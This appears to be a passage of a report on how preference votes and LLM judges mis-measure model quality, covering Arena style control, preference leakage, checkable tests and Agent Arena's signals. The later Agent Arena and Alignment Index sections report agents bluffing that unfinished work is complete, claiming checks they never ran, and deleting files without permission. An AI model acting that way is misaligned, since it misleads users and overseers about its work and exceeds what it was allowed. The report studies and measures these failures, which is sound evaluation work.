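Liu (2026) compared battles between models of similar strength. The analysis used about 98,000 Arena battles and 11 features, including word count, bold type, hedging and sycophancy. Given one random win and one random loss, the features alone ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the two models' overall win rates were within 5 percentage points, that figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14.

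Much of the simple association between length and winning therefore seems to come from stronger models writing longer answers. Arena's regression accounts for this by including a score for every model, but it doesn't account for differences among a single model's answers, which may be longer on prompts where the model has more to contribute.

The evidence is too weak to support Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". Style predicted the winner only a little better than chance in close battles, and a well-organised answer may also be the better one. A proper test would take the same answers, vary their length or formatting at random and ask people to vote. LMSYS said in 2024 it planned such randomised trials.

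### Features outside the regression

Style control can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for the features it includes. The standard version leaves out expressed confidence, and the 2025 extension covered cheerfulness rather than confidence.

In the worked example, training lowered quality by 0.2 and raised a superficial feature by one standard deviation, with *b* at 0.5. That feature can be split into length and confidence, which each rise by one standard deviation. Voters add 0.3 for length and 0.2 for confidence. This version of the example assumes that the regression estimates both effects correctly.

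| Features held fixed | Measured change (log-odds) | Win rate | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | 57.4% | +52 |
| Length | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Length and confidence | −0.2 | 45.0% | −35 |

Controlling for length removes the false gain but makes a real loss look like a tie, so the developer would see no reason to withdraw the model.

In real data, length could absorb part of the effect of confidence, as lists absorbed part of the effect of length. If each extra standard deviation of length usually came with half a standard deviation of confidence, and the regression had no term for confidence, the length coefficient would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The measured change would then be −0.1, closer to the true value but only by chance. If a model became more confident without writing more, the length correction would remove none of the effect of confidence.

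Adding a term for confidence would help in this example, but in practice confidence is a fault only when it doesn't match accuracy. A model that is usually right should sound more confident than one that is usually wrong. A single coefficient would adjust for confidence the same way in both, and Arena's votes don't record which answers were correct.

The most serious limitation of style control is that it doesn't account for accuracy. Suppose two answers have the same length and formatting, and the voter picks the incorrect one because its error is hard to spot. All the style terms are zero, so the win counts entirely toward the score of the model that wrote the incorrect answer.

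The experimental Maverick ranked fifth with style control, which gives some idea of how much tuning can survive the correction. Part of its lead over the public version may be real quality, but Meta probably tuned more than length and Markdown.

### Whether style is part of quality

LMSYS calls style features confounders and adds that what counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, which is a better description. A confounder influences both the cause and the outcome, as when hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings. A mediator is a step between them, as when a model writes a longer answer and the voter likes it because it is longer. Statistics can help estimate how much of a model's success comes about this way, but whether to count that success depends on the purpose of the ranking.

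One argument for leaving style out of the rankings is that it is easy to change. Adding one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt raised its AlpacaEval score by 14 percentage points without making the model more capable. Dubois and colleagues add that people usually read a benchmark as a judgment of the model, so the score should not depend heavily on the prompt. Voters' preference for long answers can also lead them to accept errors. In Wu and Aji's study, crowd workers preferred long answers with major mistakes to short correct ones.

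One argument for counting style in rankings is that it affects how useful an answer is to the reader. A numbered list may serve a person following instructions on a phone better than a dense paragraph. Few people tell a chatbot how long its answers should be, so most get its default style. LMSYS wrote that human preference is about "not just what you say, but how you say it", and Arena has described tone, formatting and emotional resonance, alongside helpfulness, as parts of preference. Choosing the right length, such as a long explanation for a hard question and a sentence for an easy one, is also a useful skill, but style control gives a model no credit for extra length where it helps.

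Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of a ranking. Someone choosing a chatbot to use as is has good reason to care about its style. A developer who wants to know whether training improved the substance of the answers needs to measure substance separately from style.

One can move any amount of a feature from the bias into the quality without changing any predicted vote. The ordinary ranking counts all of the voters' response to length as quality, and the style-controlled ranking counts none of it. The right amount is probably in between, since some of the extra length carries information and some is padding, so it makes sense to look at both rankings. If one model beats another in both, its lead doesn't depend on how much of the length effect counts as quality, although it may still depend on confidence or on errors that voters missed. Arena publishes both versions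 of its text, vision, search and document rankings.

### The votes used for training

Style control changes how Arena turns votes into scores, but not the votes themselves. In the dataset of 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in July 2025, each row records the voter's original choice, with the token and Markdown counts in a separate field. A reward model trained on those choices will learn the voters' preference for longer responses unless the developer corrects for it separately. The same is true of data that developers get directly from Arena.

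In the worked example, training on the votes would still make answers longer, more confident and worse. Only the reported result would change, from a gain of 52 points to a tie.

The corrected ranking changes what developers gain by tuning for the leaderboard. If they choose between variants by style-controlled score, and the length coefficient is right, extra length no longer helps, but extra confidence still does. A variant one standard deviation more confident than another, but otherwise identical, would score 35 points higher.

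## Checking preference scores against tests, experts and observed behaviour

Even with style control, a model can raise its Arena score by sounding confident or by making errors that voters miss. Detecting those gains requires evidence other than votes. LLM judges are the most convenient alternative, but they often resemble the voters more than they seem to.

### Judges validated against votes

Designers of benchmarks with LLM judges usually defend them by showing how closely they reproduce Arena's ranking. For example, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 hard Arena prompts, as proof that Arena-Hard is consistent with human preferences. The correlation does show this, but it doesn't show that Arena-Hard measures quality, because a judge can match a biased ranking by having the same bias.

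Suppose that quality and a superficial feature vary independently across models, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that Arena's voters have a *b* of 0.5. With no random noise, three possible judges would compare as follows:

| Judge's *b* | Correlation with Arena | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The judge that measures only quality agrees least with Arena. A designer who picked judges by their agreement with Arena would therefore choose a judge with twice the voters' bias over it.

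If the models differ widely in quality, the correlation hardly distinguishes between judges, because almost any competent judge can tell a strong model from a weak one. With quality varying three times as much as the feature, the judges with a *b* of 0 and 1 would both correlate with Arena at 0.99.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared how eight leading models scored on Arena, on Arena-Hard and on two collections of questions with known answers, HELM and LiveBench:

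| | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Arena (human votes) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94, and Arena and Arena-Hard at 0.81. The correlation with LiveBench was 0.65 for Arena and 0.51 for Arena-Hard. Arena's votes therefore track tests of knowledge and reasoning to some extent, and they do so better than Arena-Hard's LLM judge. If Arena-Hard resembled LiveBench only through what it shares with Arena, it would correlate with LiveBench at about 0.53 (0.81 × 0.65), which is close to the actual figure. The judge seems to have added little information about correctness beyond what it had in common with the voters.

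Eight models are too few to be confident of this, because a correlation of 0.65 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.93. The models were also all strong, and correlations tend to be lower within a narrow range of ability than across a whole leaderboard.

### Higher judge scores without more knowledge

For a larger test, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench (short for Substance Outweighs Style) from 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has 152,380 questions, all with known answers. They used it to study small Llama 3 models before and after training with DPO on a public preference dataset called UltraFeedback. The three models had first learned from different sets of example answers:

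| Example answers | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference training raised the Magpie model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 18.0% to 40.8%, a gain of about 200 Elo points. Its safety score rose by 5 points, so some of the improvement was real. But its world knowledge fell slightly, and the changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have concluded that the model had become much better in general.

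GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and another version of GPT-4 judged Arena-Hard. Closely related judges therefore provided both the training signal and the evaluation, the arrangement most likely to hide a shared error. The drop in knowledge is consistent but small, and Feuer and colleagues found that some other training methods did better than DPO in this experiment.

To see what influenced the judge's overall scores, they also asked it to rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated across models with style at 0.999, with correctness at 0.88 and with conciseness at 0.11. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the judge gave all its ratings together and a general impression may have influenced each of them, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of human raters.

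A second experiment is more direct. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from the best model and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost:

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, penalised brevity nearly five times as heavily as a major error, so its scores are a poor guide to accuracy. As a small model, it may have missed the errors rather than given them little weight, but the score is the same either way. Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums and found that the ranking hardly changed, another sign that the scores depend only modestly on knowledge of the subject.

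### Newer judges and research proposals

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones on a different task, scoring research ideas. They took 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by making the claims more confident or the vision grander. Others removed the supporting substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail, and a few combined weak substance with persuasive wording.

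Six judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. On average, the four general-purpose judges rated the stronger, plainly written idea above the weaker, persuasively written one in only 55.4% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected by chance.

The average also hides large differences between judges, and the claim in the paper's title holds for only some of them. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B gave the stronger idea a higher score in 94% of these pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 63%, so larger models were not always better judges.

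Some of what Ji and colleagues count as style bias is also defensible, because changes in presentation affected clarity scores most, and clarity should depend on presentation. Feasibility scores were the next most affected, which is harder to defend. Two people checked 240 pairs meant to differ only in style and judged the quality unchanged in 89.7% of them, so about one rewrite in ten may have altered more than the style.

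When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style, the biases changed about 16% of the top 30 on average, compared with the ranking of the plain versions. Someone using such a judge to decide which ideas to fund would reject some because of how they were written.

Asking a judge to account for style raised its success rate against persuasive but weak ideas from 55.4% to only 57.1%. A small helper model, trained to identify the style and warn the judge about it, raised the rate to 89.9%. Ji and colleagues trained the helper on 2,000 examples, and it may work less well on kinds of persuasion missing from those examples.

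A judge that is insensitive to style can still fail to recognise better ideas. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, received a fixed set of background literature, its scores barely changed with presentation. But it never scored the better idea higher in pairs that differed in substance. An audit that tested only for style bias would have rated it one of the best judges.

### Judges related to the models they judge

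Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a closely related model then judges the student, it may score the student's answers higher because they share its format and wording. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three teachers also served as judges. Li and colleagues paired the students and compared each one's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the excess is a fifth of that, for a leakage score of 20%. The table averages the scores from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval:

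| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest score was 37.1%, for the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard. If the effect was equal for both judges, each chose its own student about 69% of the time.

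The scores near zero in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and Llama had no bias towards their students, or that they had the same bias. The measure compares the two judges with each other, so any preference they share cancels out. Distinguishing these possibilities would require an answer key or a judge with different preferences.

Leakage increased with the share of the student model's training data that came from the judge, and the smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as format. Outsiders can rarely check for leakage because most developers don't disclose what they trained on.

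LLM judges may also favour their own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong models may favour their own answers because those answers are better, and that earlier studies could hardly tell whether this was the reason because they relied mostly on subjective tasks. Arena's comparison with human voters helps to separate bias from better answers, although voters also make mistakes.

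### Tests with checkable answers

A model's tone doesn't affect its score on tests that check its answers against a key or run its code. A wrong date for a treaty loses the mark whether the model sounds certain or hesitant, and a program that crashes fails however well the model explains it. These tests therefore catch the errors that voters are most likely to miss, but they are little help in judging whether an explanation is clear, a summary covers the right points or advice is sensible.

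Tests also contain errors. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of software engineering, models try to fix real problems in public Python projects, and the projects' tests are run on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), OpenAI based this decision on an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working programs.

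These were the problems most likely to be faulty, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems in SWE-bench Verified were sound, about 16% of its 500 problems would be flawed. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer version built to limit this exposure, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the old one, though the newer tasks are also harder.

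Contamination can inflate a test score much as tuning for voters inflates an Arena score. But a memorised solution helps on one benchmark, while people's preference for confident answers can affect every evaluation that relies on their judgement. A model that gains on Arena and on several unrelated tests has probably improved. If it gains only on Arena, it may have become more helpful in ways the tests don't cover, or only more persuasive.

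### Experts with time and sources

Experts can assess the open-ended answers that tests can't, provided they have time to check facts. The graduate students who reviewed Arena battles for Chiang and colleagues spent several minutes on each one. They agreed with the crowd that GPT-4-Turbo was better than Llama-2-13b, but their verdicts imply a lead of 330 to 360 Elo points, while the crowd's votes imply only about 250. The crowd would understate the gap in this way if it missed some of the weaker model's errors.

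Models at the top of the leaderboard are much closer together than that, so their order could depend on what voters miss. Having experts settle the order would take a long time. A 7-point lead between two models would be twice its standard error only after almost 10,000 direct comparisons. At four minutes each, that is over 650 hours of expert time for one pair of models.

Experts still share some tastes. In Yang and colleagues' study of legal documents, much of the lawyers' preference for the better versions was associated with length, and it is unclear how much of that was bias. Experts are most useful for catching errors of fact or reasoning that they can document, and less useful for settling disputes about what makes a good answer.

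The "expert" in Arena's Expert leaderboard, available since November 2025, refers to the prompts, which require specialist knowledge. The votes still come from the visitors who wrote those prompts. These visitors probably know more about the subject than most people, but they don't have to look anything up, and they may share the liking for technical detail that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe.

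### What users do with an agent's work

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that doesn't use pairwise votes. Visitors give a job, such as fixing a program or preparing a document, to an agent, which is a model with tools such as a web browser and a command line. The site chooses the model at random, since users might otherwise give their hardest jobs to the models they trust most. It then compares each model's average results with the average across all models.

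The original leaderboard averaged five signals:

| Signal | What counted in a model's favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task was "approve" | User |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contained more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent needed few further commands after one failed | Computer |
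| Tool hallucination | The agent didn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

User reactions to an agent's work are better evidence than a vote on two chat answers, because people often try to use what the agent made, and faults such as a broken website are then hard to overlook. But three of the five signals still depended on whether the user was satisfied, and users can be satisfied with incomplete work.

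Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls bluffing. Suppose one agent finishes 80% of its tasks and admits failure on the rest. Another finishes 75% and bluffs on the remaining 25%, and users catch 60% of those bluffs. If users approve whatever they believe is finished, they will approve 80% of the honest agent's tasks and 85% of the bluffing agent's.

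Arena has since revised most of these signals. According to its changelog, the original steerability score looked only at how an agent handled corrections, so an agent that needed no corrections got no credit. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with a measure of how often commands fail. An LLM judge now decides what counts as a failure, because the old rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors inside longer commands.

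Arena retired the tool hallucination signal in November because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). It was one of two original signals that came from the computer alone. The other, which tracks whether a command failed, now relies on an LLM judge, though that is a much more definite question than which answer is better. Both changes were reasonable, but they leave the leaderboard with fewer measurements that are independent of both people's approval and models' judgments.

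The amount of data is no longer a constraint. The Agent Arena Index covers 10.9 million sessions, and Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), one of six narrower rankings introduced in November, covers more than a million. On 22 November, the *Coding Index* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among 69 models, 107 points ahead of the next. A lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but more sessions can't correct for something users consistently fail to notice. Arena also publishes the scores for each signal, so readers can check whether a model leads on command-line reliability as well as praise.

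### The Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, is designed to detect failures that approval can hide. It measures how often agents act without permission, claim to have finished work they haven't, or attribute decisions to the user that the user never made. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that alignment was improving from one model generation to the next, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

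At first, Arena relied on users' objections to find failures. Since a revision on 17 November, LLM judges from several developers have reviewed each sampled session in full, including the agent's tool calls and their results. A session counts as a failure only if most judges agree. In one of Arena's examples, a user asks for slides that include everything in some notes, and the agent covers seven of the eight points and hands over the slides without comment. The user might approve the result, but under the new rules it counts as a deceptive completion.

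This is a much better use of LLM judges than asking which answer they prefer. Whether an agent ran the tests it says it ran is a question of fact, and the session record usually contains the answer. Some failures will still escape. If three judges each miss 30% of failures independently, the majority will miss about 22%. If they all miss the same ones, the majority will miss 30% and the panel will be no better than a single judge. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, judges from three model families often accepted the same wrong answers, so independence isn't a safe assumption. (Those judges had no record to consult, which probably made their task harder.)

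After the revision, most models had higher failure rates, but Arena reports that the rankings stayed broadly the same, which is mildly reassuring. A stronger check would be to have people review the complete records of a random sample of sessions, including sessions that the judges had passed.

An agent that bluffs successfully can still lead the Agent Arena Index, because Arena keeps the Alignment Index separate. Someone choosing an agent should look at both.

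In July 2026 Arena also added a correctness check for chat, a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their responses as well as by human preference, with adjusted scores for text and search. A model no longer gets full credit there for winning votes with false claims, a problem that style control does not address. Later that month Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score until enough human votes arrive. If Arena calibrates those scores to its votes, they will reproduce the voters' mistakes.

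### Training on checkable answers

Better evaluations reveal a bias after training has produced it. Developers can also avoid some of the bias during training by rewarding answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that passes tests.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), so confident and cautious correct answers keep their original proportions. Overall confidence changes only because correct answers become more common.

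Say that a model starts out correct 30% of the time, and that 40% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong answers sound confident. Here are the effects of two different rewards, with β at 0.5:

| | Correct | Sound confident |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 68% |
| Reward for correct answers | 76% | 50% |
| Reward for confident answers | 20% | 94% |

Rewarding correctness makes this model sound less confident because its confident answers were usually wrong. The same reward would increase confidence in a model whose confident answers were mostly right. This is consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which the gap between the judge's verdicts and actual accuracy stopped widening when Zhou rewarded correct answers.

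Automatic checks protect only against the errors they test for. A reward for the final answer does not directly penalise a padded or misleading explanation. An incomplete test also gives the model a new target to optimise for, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the two easiest tests. No program can verify the answers to many of the requests people bring to a chatbot, such as how to word an apology or whether to change jobs.

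A developer who trains on both kinds of task will therefore still need another reward for tasks without checkable answers. If that reward comes from preferences and favours a superficial feature, the bias can also spread to tasks with checkable answers, because the same model responds to both. A correctness reward would discourage the feature only where it made answers less accurate. For example, if a confident tone did not affect the accuracy of mathematical solutions, the mathematics training would not discourage it.

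Leading developers seldom publish how much they rely on each kind of reward in training, but preferences remain in use. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Skywork trained its 2025 reward models on 26 million preference pairs. In October 2026, Arena described a method for training image models that combines a reward learned from 5 million votes cast on its site with scores for meeting explicit criteria. The method raised the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, which is also based on votes from visitors to the site.
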